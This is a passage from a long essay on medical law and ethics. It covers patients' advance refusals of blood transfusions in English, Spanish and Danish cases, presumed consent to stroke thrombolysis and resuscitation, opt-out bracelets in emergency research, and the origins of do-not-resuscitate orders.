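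Shulman had no evidence that anyone had pressed Malette to sign her card. There was considerable evidence of pressure in *Re T*, the 1992 English case in which Lord Donaldson said that graver decisions require greater capacity. T was 20 and 34 weeks pregnant when she went into the hospital after a car accident. Her mother was a Jehovah's Witness, and T still held some of the beliefs, although she was not a Witness herself. After spending time alone with her mother, she told the staff she did not want blood. When she asked about a substitute, they told her that one existed and that transfusions were seldom needed after a caesarean. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, and T became so ill that doctors sedated her and put her on a ventilator. Her father and her boyfriend asked a court to authorize a transfusion.

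The Court of Appeal held that the doctors could give her blood. Lord Donaldson accepted that relatives may argue with a patient, even forcefully, as long as the final decision is the patient's own. A refusal is not the patient's own if she makes it only to please someone else or to be left in peace, or because persuasion has left her unable to think for herself. He told doctors to consider how tired, ill or drugged the patient is, and how much power the other person has over her, which may be great when a parent appeals to religion.

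Lord Donaldson also asked what T's refusal covered. She had refused blood after hearing that she would probably not need it, which does not show that she would have refused it even if she needed it to survive. This is close to the Michigan court's point about Cindy Werth. But in his view, a refusal made in advance still binds doctors if it is clearly established and applies to what has happened. He thought any real doubt should be resolved in favor of life.

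Under *Re T*, a religious upbringing can shape a refusal without making it invalid. Most people get their deepest commitments partly from their families, so if family influence alone invalidated a refusal, few believers could make one. T, however, had not joined her mother's religion, was in pain and medicated, and refused soon after being alone with her mother. A lifelong Witness whose children repeat her own settled view at the bedside is in a different position, even if they feel as strongly as T's mother did.

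Parliament has since made it easier to tell whether an advance refusal was serious. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds doctors in England and Wales only if it is in writing, is signed by the patient and a witness, and states that it applies even if life is at risk. Malette's unwitnessed card would not have met these conditions, though doctors would still have had to consider it in deciding what was in her best interests. The formalities cannot rule out family pressure, but they make it harder to sign a refusal without realising what it is for.

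### What the Madrid judge was told

Rosa Pindo Mulla, the patient in the European Court of Human Rights case *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), had taken nearly every precaution available to her against being given blood. She was a Jehovah's Witness from Ecuador who lived in Soria, in northern Spain. In August 2017, when doctors were advising surgery for a fibroid, a growth in the uterus, she signed an advance directive refusing blood even if she would die without it. Three witnesses signed it, and she placed it in the regional register, which made it available through the national one. She also signed a similar power of attorney, which she said she carried with her.

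On June 6, 2018, she went into the hospital in Soria, bleeding from the fibroid. That night a gynecologist discussed a transfusion with her, and they both signed a form recording her refusal. By the next morning her hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had fallen from 12.2 to 4.7 grams per deciliter in two days. A hematologist warned her that further bleeding could kill her, and noted that "she consciously refuses any transfusion". The hospital arranged to send her by ambulance to La Paz, a hospital in Madrid known for treating patients without transfusions. She expected doctors there to block the arteries feeding the fibroid, a procedure that needs no open surgery.

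Soon after the ambulance left, its doctor telephoned La Paz to warn that Pindo Mulla's heart might stop before she arrived. Pindo Mulla told the La Paz doctor that she refused blood. At 12:36 p.m., three La Paz anesthesiologists faxed the duty judge, who handles urgent applications, to ask how to proceed. The judge consulted a forensic doctor and a prosecutor, but neither had any information beyond the fax.

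| | What the judge learned | What was on record or easy to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A Jehovah's Witness from Soria, with no name or age | Her name and medical file |
| What she refused | "All types of treatment" | Blood only |
| Form of the refusal | Verbal | A form signed the night before, a registered directive and a power of attorney |
| Ability to decide | Unknown, as the forensic doctor noted | The ambulance crew recorded that she was conscious, oriented and cooperative |
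| Danger | Active bleeding, a hemoglobin level of 4 and a serious risk of death | The same severe anemia, though her bleeding was limited during the journey |
| People to consult | Nobody | Two representatives, with telephone numbers in her directive, and her husband, who was driving to Madrid |

The judge found no reliable evidence of a refusal and at 1:36 p.m. authorized any medical or surgical treatment needed to save the patient's life. Pindo Mulla reached La Paz between about 2:20 and 2:50. She was fully alert, but nobody asked her about blood, told her about the order or explained that surgeons were about to remove her uterus. She did not mention her refusal again. By 3:00 she was in the operating room, where she bled heavily and received three transfusions. She learned the next day what had happened.

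The Spanish courts rejected her challenge. An appeal court in Madrid held that a refusal had to be in writing, and that the copy of the Soria form in front of it lacked her signature. She had signed the original, but for reasons nobody has explained, the hospital had given her a copy with only the doctor's signature. The court also held that her advance directive did not apply, because she had been able to decide for herself at the time of the operation. It did not hold that she had ever agreed to a transfusion. If she was able to decide, the doctors should have asked her, and if she was too ill to decide, the directive should have applied.

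### How certain a refusal must be

The Grand Chamber, the European Court of Human Rights' largest panel of judges, took the case to decide how a patient's right to refuse treatment fits with the state's duty to protect life in an emergency. Its answer, in paragraphs 146 to 153 of the judgment, starts from the principle that in ordinary medical care a competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. The European Convention on Human Rights protects this right as part of private life, which a state may sometimes limit, so the Court, unlike English judges, did not call it absolute.

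When a patient's life is in real and immediate danger, doctors must be able to establish that she refused treatment freely, had capacity and understood what might follow. They must know about the refusal, which must be clear, specific and unambiguous and represent her current position. If there are reasonable grounds to doubt any of this, giving urgent life-saving treatment does not violate her autonomy.

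Doctors who are in doubt about a patient's refusal must make reasonable efforts to resolve that doubt. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances and on national law. The duty to protect the patient's life prevails only if those efforts fail to establish "to the extent necessary" that she refuses.

The European test therefore falls somewhere between Ontario's and Michigan's. As in Ontario, a doctor needs grounds for doubt. It is not enough that patients sometimes change their minds, since no earlier refusal would then be binding. The Spanish government had argued for a very high standard of proof, and told the Court that some La Paz patients accepted blood once they realized they might die. The judges answered that Pindo Mulla was as free to keep her decision as to change it, and that the crucial question was whether she still had the capacity to do either. But when doubt remains after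 a proper search, the Court favors preserving life, much as Lord Donaldson did. The phrase "to the extent necessary" leaves national courts to decide how strong the proof must be.

The duty to look for evidence is the most useful part of the test, because it stops doctors from relying on ignorance they could easily have corrected. Under the European test, Taylor could hardly have justified leaving out Donald Werth, who had been in the room when his wife refused and could have reported what she said. Donald would not have needed authority to decide for her, since he would only have been a witness to her decision. How much a doctor must do depends on the time available. In two minutes, a doctor can read a card and ask a relative standing nearby. The La Paz doctors had almost two and a half hours between sending the fax and beginning the operation, so they could have telephoned Soria about the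 signed form, checked the register, or asked the patient when she arrived.

All seventeen judges found that Spain had violated Pindo Mulla's right to respect for her private life, read together with her freedom of religion. They accepted that the duty judge had little time and that the staff had acted to save a patient, but they found fault with the process. The duty judge had transferred the decision from the patient to her doctors on incomplete and partly false information, without considering her capacity to decide, and the later courts had not corrected this. Judge Elósegui, who had served on hospital ethics committees in Spain, added in a separate opinion that a low hemoglobin level does not excuse doctors from consulting a conscious patient.

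This was a more limited victory than Malette's. The Court awarded €12,000, by nine votes to eight, for the distress the process had caused. Spain had chosen to make such directives binding, and the Court said that once a state sets up such a system and patients rely on it, the system has to work. The Court did not say that every state must obey a directive like Pindo Mulla's, or decide whether she was competent when she reached La Paz.

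### A directive that nobody doubted

Seven weeks later, in *Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights applied its new test to a country that had made a different choice. The patient, Leif Lindholm, was 67 and had been a Jehovah's Witness since he was 15. In September 2014, he fell about two meters through a roof. Scans showed blood around his brain and in his chest, and a blood thinner he was taking made the bleeding worse. He could give his name but was disoriented, and he lost consciousness the next day.

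Lindholm was carrying an advance directive, signed in February 2012, that refused blood even if doctors thought it necessary to save his life. The day after the accident, his daughter told the staff about his refusal, and they put the directive in his file. The family also said that he had been in the hospital with serious internal bleeding in 2010 and had refused a transfusion against medical advice while fully conscious.

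For three days the doctors tried to avoid giving Lindholm a transfusion. They gave him vitamin K and a drug to reduce the bleeding, and planned to give another to help his body make red blood cells. His hemoglobin still fell by about two thirds, and the pressure in his brain rose. On September 22, after consulting a medical health officer, the chief physician gave him one bag of blood. Lindholm never woke up, and died a month later of causes unrelated to the transfusion. The physician later testified that he had never doubted what the family said about Lindholm's wishes, but had to follow the rules.

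Under Danish law, a refusal of blood binds doctors only if the patient makes it during the current illness, after a health professional has explained the consequences. Such a refusal still binds them if the patient later becomes unconscious, so the Danish rule protects surgical patients more than the strict reading of *Werth* does. Doctors must take an earlier directive into account, but need not follow it if the patient needs blood to survive. Lindholm had been too confused since the accident to make a binding refusal.

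The Danish High Court ruled for the family by two judges to one. The majority thought the only remaining doubt was theoretical, and warned that under an unconditional rule anyone who arrived at the hospital unconscious would be unable to refuse blood, however clear and well documented their earlier refusal. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that parliament had been entitled to guard against the death of an unconscious patient who would have accepted treatment had he known his condition.

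The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, relying on the part of the *Pindo Mulla* test that concerns wishes expressed in advance. Doctors must take these wishes into account, but each state may decide whether to make them binding and what formalities to require. The Court tends to allow states more of this discretion, known as the margin of appreciation, when European countries disagree. In *Pindo Mulla*, it had surveyed 39 of them. Seventeen had formal systems for advance directives, seven respected clear earlier refusals without a special system, and fifteen had no specific rules on the subject. Denmark was among the seventeen, so even formal recognition can guarantee little.

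The High Court's warning is the most serious criticism of this result. A conscious patient can refuse a transfusion aloud, so a written directive matters most when the patient cannot speak, which is when Danish doctors may override it. The test is whether there are reasonable grounds to doubt the refusal, and in Lindholm's case the chief physician had none. Denmark won because national law may treat every refusal made before the current illness as not current enough, even when all the evidence about a particular patient supports the refusal.

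Denmark's health minister defended the rule in 1998, when parliament was considering it. He feared that doctors would be unable to verify whether a directive expressed the patient's settled wishes. He also thought that some patients would have preferred to live had they been conscious, and that new treatments might have changed their minds. A flat rule spares doctors from judging such evidence in an emergency, when a wrong decision to withhold blood cannot be undone. It is also hard to say whether people's earlier decisions may bind them later, but that question hardly arises for Lindholm, who had refused blood in one emergency, put the refusal in writing afterward, and never expressed a different view.

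The minister's worries are good reasons for requiring better evidence. A state could insist that a directive be dated, witnessed, discussed with a doctor before signing, and renewed every few years. Spain's register and England's witness requirement are steps in this direction. Patients can meet conditions like these while they are well, but no precaution lets someone meet the Danish condition if he arrives at the hospital confused or unconscious and stays that way.

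## The stroke patient who cannot answer

Leif Lindholm's doctors knew what he wanted and overrode it. Many patients who arrive unable to speak have signed no instructions about treatment, so their doctors have to guess what they want. For example, a woman in her seventies might collapse in a shop. She reaches the hospital awake, but her right arm is limp, she cannot speak, and she does not seem to follow questions. A scan rules out bleeding, and the doctors diagnose an ischemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery and cuts off blood to part of the brain. Nobody came with her, and her handbag holds no card refusing treatment.

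The doctors could give her a drug to dissolve the clot, a treatment called thrombolysis. It can cause bleeding in the brain, and it works much better when given early. Clinical guidelines do not recommend written consent, because the paperwork may delay treatment. According to *Changes in Informed Consent Policy and Treatment Delays in Stroke Thrombolysis*, three of Singapore's five public hospitals switched from written to verbal consent between 2014 and 2017, but this patient cannot speak, so she cannot give verbal consent.

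Her case is harder than that of an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion. Thrombolysis improves a patient's chances of recovering abilities such as speech and movement, but The Hospitalist reports that it has no short-term effect on mortality, which is why doctors dispute whether they may presume consent. A sensible person might decline the drug because she fears a brain hemorrhage more than disability. *Choices Regarding Thrombolysis Are Modified by the Way to Transfer the Messages* cites an argument that doctors should obtain informed consent because the treatment is "autonomy saving" rather than "life saving". This is reasonable for patients who can still talk, but insisting on this woman's consent means withholding the drug, and the untreated stroke may destroy the abilities she would need to make later decisions.

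### What the emergency doctrine requires

The American Law Institute set out the emergency doctrine in section 892D of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979). The stroke patient's doctor has to meet each of its conditions.

An emergency must make it "necessary or apparently necessary" to act to prevent harm to the patient. The harm does not have to be death, so the loss of speech and movement is enough. The word "apparently" protects a doctor who reasonably mistakes a seizure for a stroke.

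Another condition for treating a patient without consent is that the doctor has to act before she can get the patient's own consent. A stroke can take away speech but leave understanding intact, so a patient who cannot speak may still be able to nod, point or squeeze a hand. If the patient understands the choice and can answer in this way, she is competent and the doctor has to ask her. The woman from the shop lacks competence only because she cannot follow the questions either.

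If someone else can legally consent for her, the doctor must have no opportunity to ask that person. Finally, the doctor must have no reason to believe that she would decline, such as a card like Georgette Malette's. The doctor does not need evidence that she would agree.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Ian Shine, administrator vs. Jose Vega & another* (1999) shows what can happen when a hospital relies on the emergency and ignores the other conditions. Catherine Shine, a 29-year-old with lifelong asthma, went to Massachusetts General Hospital during a severe attack in March 1990, on the understanding that she would receive only oxygen. Dr. Jose Vega decided she needed to be intubated, which means having a tube passed into the windpipe. She argued with the staff, then ran for the exit with her sister. A physician and a security guard caught her, Vega had her wrists and ankles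 tied down, and about 45 minutes later the staff began to intubate her. She went home the next day. Two years later she had another attack, refused to go to a hospital, and died. Her father sued, claiming the first experience had left her terrified of hospitals.

The trial judge told the jury that patients may refuse treatment except in a life-threatening emergency. The Supreme Judicial Court ordered a new trial because a competent patient may refuse even then. If a patient cannot consent, the doctor should seek a family member's consent when time and circumstances permit, and may presume that the patient would agree only when they do not. The 45 minutes matter because they may have given the doctor time to ask Shine's family, even if she was too ill to decide, which the court left to a new jury. Her sister was in the building and her father had been on the telephone.

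The court also quoted an influential federal decision, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), which added that the harm from not treating the patient must be imminent and must outweigh the harm that the treatment threatens. This is usually obvious for a transfusion, but for thrombolysis the doctor has to work it out for each patient. The excuse for treating without consent weakens as the hours pass, because the likely benefit shrinks while the drug can still cause bleeding.

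### Necessity in English law

English doctors had little legal authority for treating patients who could not consent until the House of Lords decided *F v West Berkshire Health Authority* (1989), usually cited as *In re F* [1990]. F was a 36-year-old woman with a serious mental disability who had lived in a hospital since she was 14. She had begun a sexual relationship with another patient, and the evidence was that pregnancy would be disastrous for her. Her mother asked the court to declare that doctors could lawfully sterilize F. F could not consent, and nobody could consent for her, because English courts had lost the power to consent on behalf of such adults in 1960.

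The lawyer for the Official Solicitor argued that without such a power, nobody could lawfully treat an adult who was unable to consent. Lord Goff pointed out that this would also rule out treating people left unconscious by an accident or speechless by a stroke. He found another justification in necessity, an old common-law principle that excuses some otherwise unlawful acts. The helper must need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the assisted person, and must do what a reasonable person would do in the assisted person's best interests.

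One of Lord Goff's examples is similar to the case of the woman from the shop. An elderly man has a stroke and can neither speak nor move. Necessity covers the doctor who treats him, the nurse who looks after him, and even a neighbor who comes in to help. Much of this care is routine, and it may go on for years. Lord Goff thought it would be odd to call this a permanent emergency. He held that the principle is "one of necessity, not of emergency", although an emergency is a common reason why someone has to act without asking.

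The American rule is narrower. LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception* warns that the exception is mainly abused to justify treating chronically ill patients who lack capacity, and says these patients should have a legal guardian. Both rules would let a doctor give the woman thrombolysis tonight. If she never regains capacity, English carers could go on washing, feeding and treating her under the same principle, but American doctors would soon need someone with authority to decide for her.

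Necessity also has limits. Lord Goff excluded "officious intervention", which includes stepping in when someone more suitable is available and willing to help, and acting against the person's known wishes. If a patient is likely to recover consciousness soon, the surgeon should do no more than is reasonably required before then, and leave longer-term measures until the patient can discuss them. By the same reasoning, the stroke doctor may give the drug now, but should put off less urgent decisions until it is clear whether the woman will regain her understanding.

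Section 892D only excuses a doctor who treats, but Lord Brandon held that an English hospital that takes in an unconscious patient normally has a duty to treat her in her best interests. Lord Bridge reasoned that the permission and the duty should match, because otherwise a doctor could face one claim for touching the patient without consent and another for failing to care for her.

The Lords were less careful about who decides what is in a patient's best interests. They held that a doctor acts lawfully if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the treatment. In the court below, Lord Justice Neill had wanted most experts to agree that it would be unreasonable not to offer it. Lord Brandon rejected this stricter test because it would sometimes deny patients without capacity a treatment that other patients could have. But respectable doctors long disagreed about thrombolysis, so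 under his test it could be lawful either to treat the woman or not to treat her, without anyone asking what she cared about. Parliament later replaced this part of the common law with the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which requires whoever decides to consider the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values.

### What older adults say they would want

The last condition in section 892D makes the doctor presume agreement when there is no evidence either way. This would be a poor rule if most people would not want thrombolysis. Winston Chiong of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues tested the presumption by asking people in the age group most likely to need the drug whether they would want it.

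*Inability to consent does not diminish the desirability of stroke thrombolysis* (2014) surveyed 2,154 American adults aged 50 or over using two short scenarios. In one, the reader had suffered an ischemic stroke and doctors could offer thrombolysis. In the other, the reader's heart had suddenly stopped and doctors could attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). The researchers asked participants either whether they would want the treatment, or whether they would want it even if nobody could obtain their informed consent.

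| Treatment | Would want it when asked directly | Would want it if unable to consent |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombolysis after a stroke | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| CPR after a cardiac arrest | 75.9% | 83.6% |

Being unable to consent made almost no difference to the answers about thrombolysis. If the four groups were about the same size, each had about 540 people, and a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The rise of nearly eight points for CPR is too large to dismiss as chance. Perhaps a direct question makes people think about whether to refuse, while a question about being unable to consent makes them worry that doctors will leave them to die.

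A shorter paper, *Testing the presumption of consent to emergency treatment for acute ischemic stroke* (2014), compared the two treatments in what Medical News Today describes as a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 50 or over. It used CPR as the comparison because doctors already presume consent to it. Healio's *Study tested presumption of consent to emergency treatment for acute ischemic stroke* (2014) reports that similar numbers would agree to each, which suggests an empirical basis for presuming consent to both. However, the shorter and longer papers probably draw on one survey and should count as one piece of evidence, because The Hospitalist's account of Chiong's conference talk links the shorter one to the same 78.1 and 83.6 percent.

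In the survey, people imagining the situation wanted thrombolysis about as often as CPR, but the case for presuming consent is usually stronger for CPR. A patient whose heart has stopped will die without CPR, while many stroke patients survive without thrombolysis, though often with disabilities. Wrongly withholding CPR is therefore usually the worse mistake, and doctors could be justified in presuming consent to it even if fewer people wanted it.

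The American Academy of Neurology's 2022 position statement, summarized in Practical Neurology's *American Academy of Neurology Issues Ethical Guidance on Consent During Ischemic Stroke*, supports a presumption of consent to thrombolysis. Doctors should give priority to any wishes the patient has documented, then consider what she might want given her beliefs, and use her best interests only if they can discover neither. The Academy warns that advance directives are often too specific or too general to help, and tend to deal with terminal illness. Ms B's doctors, for example, told her that her living will was not specific enough. Relias Media's *Informed Consent Practices for Acute Stroke Treatment Vary* cites the statement with Chiong among its authors, so it is not wholly independent support for his conclusion.

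Hospitals still differ in how they handle consent. Staff interviewed in Nova Scotia for *Analysis of Thrombolysis Process for Acute Ischemic Stroke* said that relatives who could decide for a patient were hard to find at some times of day. Some physicians wanted a long conversation about the drug, some preferred a checklist, and others thought they needed no consent. The paper concludes that any consent process slows treatment, so a doctor who wants to respect the patient's wishes has to decide how long to spend finding them out.

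### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that 1,000 patients like the woman from the shop arrive and that 760 of them would want thrombolysis, in line with the survey, but the doctors cannot tell which ones. If they treat everyone, 240 people receive a drug they would have declined, whereas if they treat nobody, 760 go without a drug they would have wanted. Treating everyone therefore causes fewer than a third as many mistakes.

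If giving an unwanted treatment is as bad as withholding a wanted one, doctors should presume consent whenever more than half of patients would want the treatment. But many people think it is worse to do something unwanted to a person's body than to fail to do something wanted. Suppose each unwanted treatment is *k* times as bad as each wrongly withheld one. Treating everyone results in 240 unwanted treatments, and treating nobody withholds 760 wanted ones, so treating everyone is better as long as *k* is below about 3.2. More generally, treating everyone is better when the share of patients who would want the treatment is greater than *k* / (*k* + 1).

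| How many times worse unwanted treatment is | Share who must want the treatment | Treat everyone if 76% would want it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally bad) | More than 50% | Yes |
| 2 | More than 67% | Yes |
| 3 | More than 75% | Yes, narrowly |
| 4 | More than 80% | No |
| 9 | More than 90% | No |

The value of *k* depends on a moral judgment, so no survey can supply it. The law of battery is too strict a guide. Someone who starts from it might set *k* very high, since it does not let a doctor treat one competent patient against her will in order to save three others. But Catherine Shine refused and her doctor overrode her decision, whereas the 240 have made no decision to override. Their complaint is that the doctor guessed wrong, and the 760 could make the same complaint about a doctor who withheld the drug.

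The physical consequences do not clearly favor either side. Bleeding in the brain can kill, but an untreated stroke can leave someone unable to speak for the rest of her life. The count also measures mismatches with what people would have wanted, not injuries. Some of the 240 will recover better because of the drug and may be glad of it, and some of the 760 would have gained nothing from it. It seems hard to justify a *k* above three for patients who have expressed no view, so the presumption holds, but narrowly. If only half of patients wanted a treatment, the presumption would fail as soon as unwanted treatment counted as even slightly worse than withholding wanted treatment.

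The figure of 760 is less reliable than it looks, because the people surveyed were only imagining a stroke. Their answers also varied with attitudes that a doctor might be able to detect. People who had more confidence in the medical system, or who relied more on statistics when making decisions, were more likely to want thrombolysis. If a neighbor says the woman has avoided doctors all her life, 76 percent is no longer the right estimate for her. Predicting one patient's wishes from such facts raises further problems, but the doctor does not need a precise prediction to see that it is worth asking the neighbor a second question.

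### Consent that nobody gave

Counting errors assumes that what patients would have said matters morally. That is not obvious, since the woman from the shop has not agreed to anything. Enoch combines the two objections to hypothetical consent into a dilemma, using the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between theories of consent based on a person's will and those based on her reasons. If consent matters because it shows what she wills, her imagined consent is useless, but if it matters because it shows that she has good reasons to accept the drug, the doctor can act on those reasons directly.

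Enoch replies that a fact can help explain something even if it depends on a deeper fact. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. A biologist explaining what the substance does in the body may need to know only that it is soluble, because any of those structures would have the same effect. Similarly, the doctor may need to know only that the stroke patient would have agreed, whatever her reasons.

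This answers the second half of the dilemma. Enoch answers the first half with his distinction between sovereignty and nonalienation. The doctor cannot let the woman make the final decision by guessing, but can still avoid treating her in a way that goes against her deep commitments.

On Enoch's account, wrongly withholding the drug from one of the 1,000 patients is likely to be a more serious mistake than wrongly giving it, as well as a more common one. Probably few of the 240 who would refuse the drug have a deep commitment against it. More of them would decline because they dislike the odds or distrust hospitals, and unless that distrust runs very deep, treating them would not make their lives conflict with their commitments. Most of the 760 who would accept the drug do have commitments that depend on being able to speak, move and understand, such as their work, their friendships or their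 faith.

He suggests that a transfusion might be permissible in roughly all and only the cases where the patient would have consented. But if the same is true of thrombolysis, a doctor who treats all 1,000 patients acts impermissibly toward about 240 of them. The doctor couldn't be blamed, because he cannot know which ones, but a rule of treating everyone needs some other justification for treating those patients.

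The obvious alternative is that the doctor may treat the woman simply because treatment is good for her. This is close to Lord Brandon's view in *In re F*, and it avoids the awkward consequence, since the drug may well be in the interests of someone who would have turned it down. Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, support it indirectly by arguing that the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices do not carry over to choices they never make. People often enjoy deciding for themselves, but a patient does not get that enjoyment when someone else works out what she would have chosen. Parents let children make decisions so that they learn to make better ones, but a patient learns nothing from a decision that others imagine for her.

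Broström and Johansson also doubt that there is always a clear answer to what a patient would choose. Competence comes in degrees, so someone has to specify which competent version of the patient is choosing. The patient as she was yesterday might dread life with a damaged brain and want the drug at any risk. A version of her who had lived with a disability for a year might find it more bearable and be less willing to risk a hemorrhage. Chiong's survey measured the first kind of preference. That may be the best evidence available, but it does not prove that the first kind should carry more authority than the second.

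For the unknown woman, interests seem to provide the simpler justification. The doctor wants to save her speech because speech is valuable to nearly everyone, and would have the same reason even if Chiong had never run a survey. But interests don't so easily explain why a patient's religion gives the doctor a reason to hesitate, as it does with Enoch's Christian Scientist. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that if doctors should not give such a patient blood, it is because surviving in that way would be bad for her. Enoch finds this unconvincing, because the believer may accept that survival would be good for her and still think the treatment forbidden, much as someone may refuse to steal money she badly needs.

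A patient's interests also depend on her values, even when she has no religious objection to treatment. Whether a given chance of walking again is worth a given risk of hemorrhage depends on how much each outcome matters to her. A doctor who is trying only to benefit her therefore has to find out what she cares about, and relatives' reports of what she would have said are among the best evidence. Hypothetical consent is then a tool for finding out what is good for her. Broström and Johansson distinguish such a tool from a criterion that makes a decision right. Asking "what would she have wanted?" keeps much of its practical appeal even if it is only a tool.

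The most plausible position is that the woman's interests justify the doctor in starting treatment when he knows nothing else about her, but that learning about her commitments can remove this justification, even if treatment would still be good for her. Lord Goff's principle similarly allows a helper to act in a person's best interests, but not against her known wishes.

### Letting people refuse in advance

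Doctors can avoid some of the 240 unwanted treatments if people who object have an easy way to say so beforehand, and can keep the presumption for everyone else. It also makes sense to have the 240 who object record their wishes, rather than the 760 who agree, because there are fewer of them.

Researchers have also presumed consent in emergency medicine trials, where the case for doing so is weaker than in ordinary treatment. A trial compares treatments because nobody yet knows which is better, and it is partly for the benefit of future patients. In stroke trials, researchers commonly ask a relative to consent, but *Clinical equipoise and ethical challenges in expanding endovascular stroke thrombectomy practice* calls this an imperfect substitute for the patient's own consent, and sometimes there is no relative to ask. Since 1996, American regulations have let researchers enroll patients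 without consent in some trials of treatments for life-threatening emergencies, provided they first consult the communities where the trial will take place and publicize it there.

Some research teams have also offered bracelets to people who want to opt out. In the 2000s, people living near hospitals that were testing PolyHeme, an experimental blood substitute, could wear one to keep paramedics from enrolling them after a serious injury. Like Malette's card, a bracelet gives the helper a reason to believe the wearer would decline. It is easier to find than a card in a purse, and because it refers to a specific study, it leaves little doubt about what the wearer is refusing.

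Paramedics learn much less from a missing bracelet than from one that is worn. To opt out, people have to hear about the trial, understand it, send for a bracelet, and wear it every day against the small chance of a serious accident. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 people would object to a study but only 24 of them wear a bracelet. The other 216 would still be enrolled against their wishes. Among everyone without a bracelet, about 78 percent would be willing to take part, barely more than the 76 percent in the whole group. If half of the objectors wore one, the share would be about 86 percent. Researchers who hand out a few dozen bracelets in a large city therefore cannot assume that everyone without one agrees to take part.

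In *The role of the enrolling clinician in emergency research*, Sahan, Cowan and Sheehan (2025) argue that, as a further safeguard, the clinician at the scene should judge whether the exception to consent applies to each patient. At present, an institution approves a whole study for enrollment without consent, and clinicians then enroll every patient who qualifies. Under the proposal, a clinician who hears from a bystander that the patient hates the idea of medical experiments could leave him out, even though he has no bracelet. But clinicians may judge inconsistently, or leave out kinds of patients they find difficult, which would also distort the trial's results. Requiring them to write down a reason for each exclusion would help expose such patterns.

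Stroke units could adopt the bracelet for ordinary care, but it would suit few patients, because thrombolysis is one of many emergency treatments and hardly anyone will wear a separate bracelet for each. An entry in an electronic medical record would be less trouble for the patient, but it would work only if the hospital could find it within minutes and it specified whether she objects to this drug or only to being kept alive with severe brain damage. Hospitals already have a standard entry of this kind for CPR, the do-not-resuscitate order.

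## Do-not-resuscitate orders and predictions of a patient's wishes

When a patient's heart stops, he loses consciousness within seconds, and nobody can ask him what he wants. Brain damage begins almost at once, so there is barely time to look for a record of his wishes. Hospitals therefore settle the question beforehand. Most treatments require a doctor's order, but staff attempt CPR on anyone whose heart stops unless the patient's record contains a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order.

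### How the default arose

In 1960, a team at Johns Hopkins reported that rescuers could keep a patient's blood moving by pressing rhythmically on the chest. Many of the team's first patients had collapsed suddenly under anesthetic and had a good chance of recovering. The technique needed no equipment, and hospitals were soon using it on almost everyone who died, including people in the last days of a fatal illness.

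Staff who found this cruel made private arrangements. Some deliberately responded slowly, which they called a "slow code". In 1984, a grand jury reported that staff at a hospital in Queens, New York, had put purple dots on the cards of patients they were not to resuscitate. Patients and families often did not know about such signals, and afterward it was hard to find out who had decided.

Written orders were meant to bring decisions against resuscitation into the open. In 1974, the American Heart Association's standards for CPR advised doctors to record such decisions in the patient's notes. Two years later, two Boston hospitals published some of the first formal policies. Beth Israel Hospital's policy required a competent patient's informed choice before a doctor could write the order.

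Unlike an advance directive, a DNR order comes from a doctor, and nurses can act on it immediately without interpreting it. A post on the medical blog KevinMD (2017) describes the American version as signed by both doctor and patient. Under Swedish rules, the responsible physician makes the decision, with the patient's consent if possible (Pettersson, Hedström and Höglund, *The ethics of DNR-decisions in oncology and hematology care*, 2020). An order may therefore carry out a patient's informed refusal or record a doctor's judgment that CPR would do no good. It covers only CPR, so the patient can still have antibiotics or surgery.

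Outside a hospital, rescuers also have to learn that a DNR order exists. *Termination of prehospital resuscitative efforts* examined 1,275 cases in which Danish emergency physicians decided whether to attempt resuscitation. They made no attempt on 633 patients. Someone had presented a DNR order for only 36 of these, even though the study counted a relative's spoken instructions as an order. Many of the others were presumably past saving. Like a missing bracelet in the PolyHeme trial, the lack of an order at the scene is only weak evidence that the patient wanted CPR.

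### How often CPR works

About 10 percent of people whose hearts stop outside a hospital survive, as do about 20 percent of those whose hearts stop inside one, according to Sabina Hunziker of the University of Basel in Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation*. She adds that around half of the survivors have cognitive limitations and only a quarter can go on living at home without help. If that quarter applies in both settings, about five of every 100 people whose hearts stop in a hospital return to an independent life, compared with two or three of every 100 whose hearts stop elsewhere. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions*, a summary of a 2025 trial, gives a similar survival rate for hospitals but puts neurological damage nearer 40 percent.

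Most people expect CPR to work much better than it does. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* used a survey that asked 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 or over whether they would want CPR and how likely a 70-year-old was to leave the hospital alive after receiving it outside a hospital. About 65 percent wanted CPR, but only 9.3 percent knew the odds. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse, after adjustment for health and social background, which implies that about 49 percent of them wanted CPR. Some of them may have looked up the odds because they were already inclined to refuse, so informing everyone might have a smaller effect.

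In Chiong's American surveys, at least three-quarters of older adults wanted CPR, but preferences based on a mistaken belief about survival are not a good guide to informed choices, which weakens the case for presuming consent. If only half of informed people want CPR, the presumption is justified only if wrongly withholding it is worse than wrongly giving it. An unwanted attempt usually fails, and the patient dies as he would have without it, but with broken ribs and strangers around him. In the worst case, he survives with the brain damage he had hoped to avoid.

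Trying to resuscitate a stranger who collapses in the street still seems justified, because it is the person's only chance of survival. The presumption in favor of resuscitation is harder to defend for a frail patient who has been in the hospital for a week, because her odds may be worse than average and her doctors have had time to ask her what she wants.

### Two tattoos

In 2017, paramedics brought an unconscious 70-year-old man to Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami with "Do Not Resuscitate" tattooed across his chest and his signature underneath. He had chronic lung disease, diabetes and a high blood alcohol level. He carried no identification, and the staff could not find any relatives. Medical Xpress' *US man's tattoo leaves doctors with life-or-death dilemma* (2017) reports that the doctors at first decided not to honor the tattoo, because they did not want to choose an irreversible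 path while uncertain.

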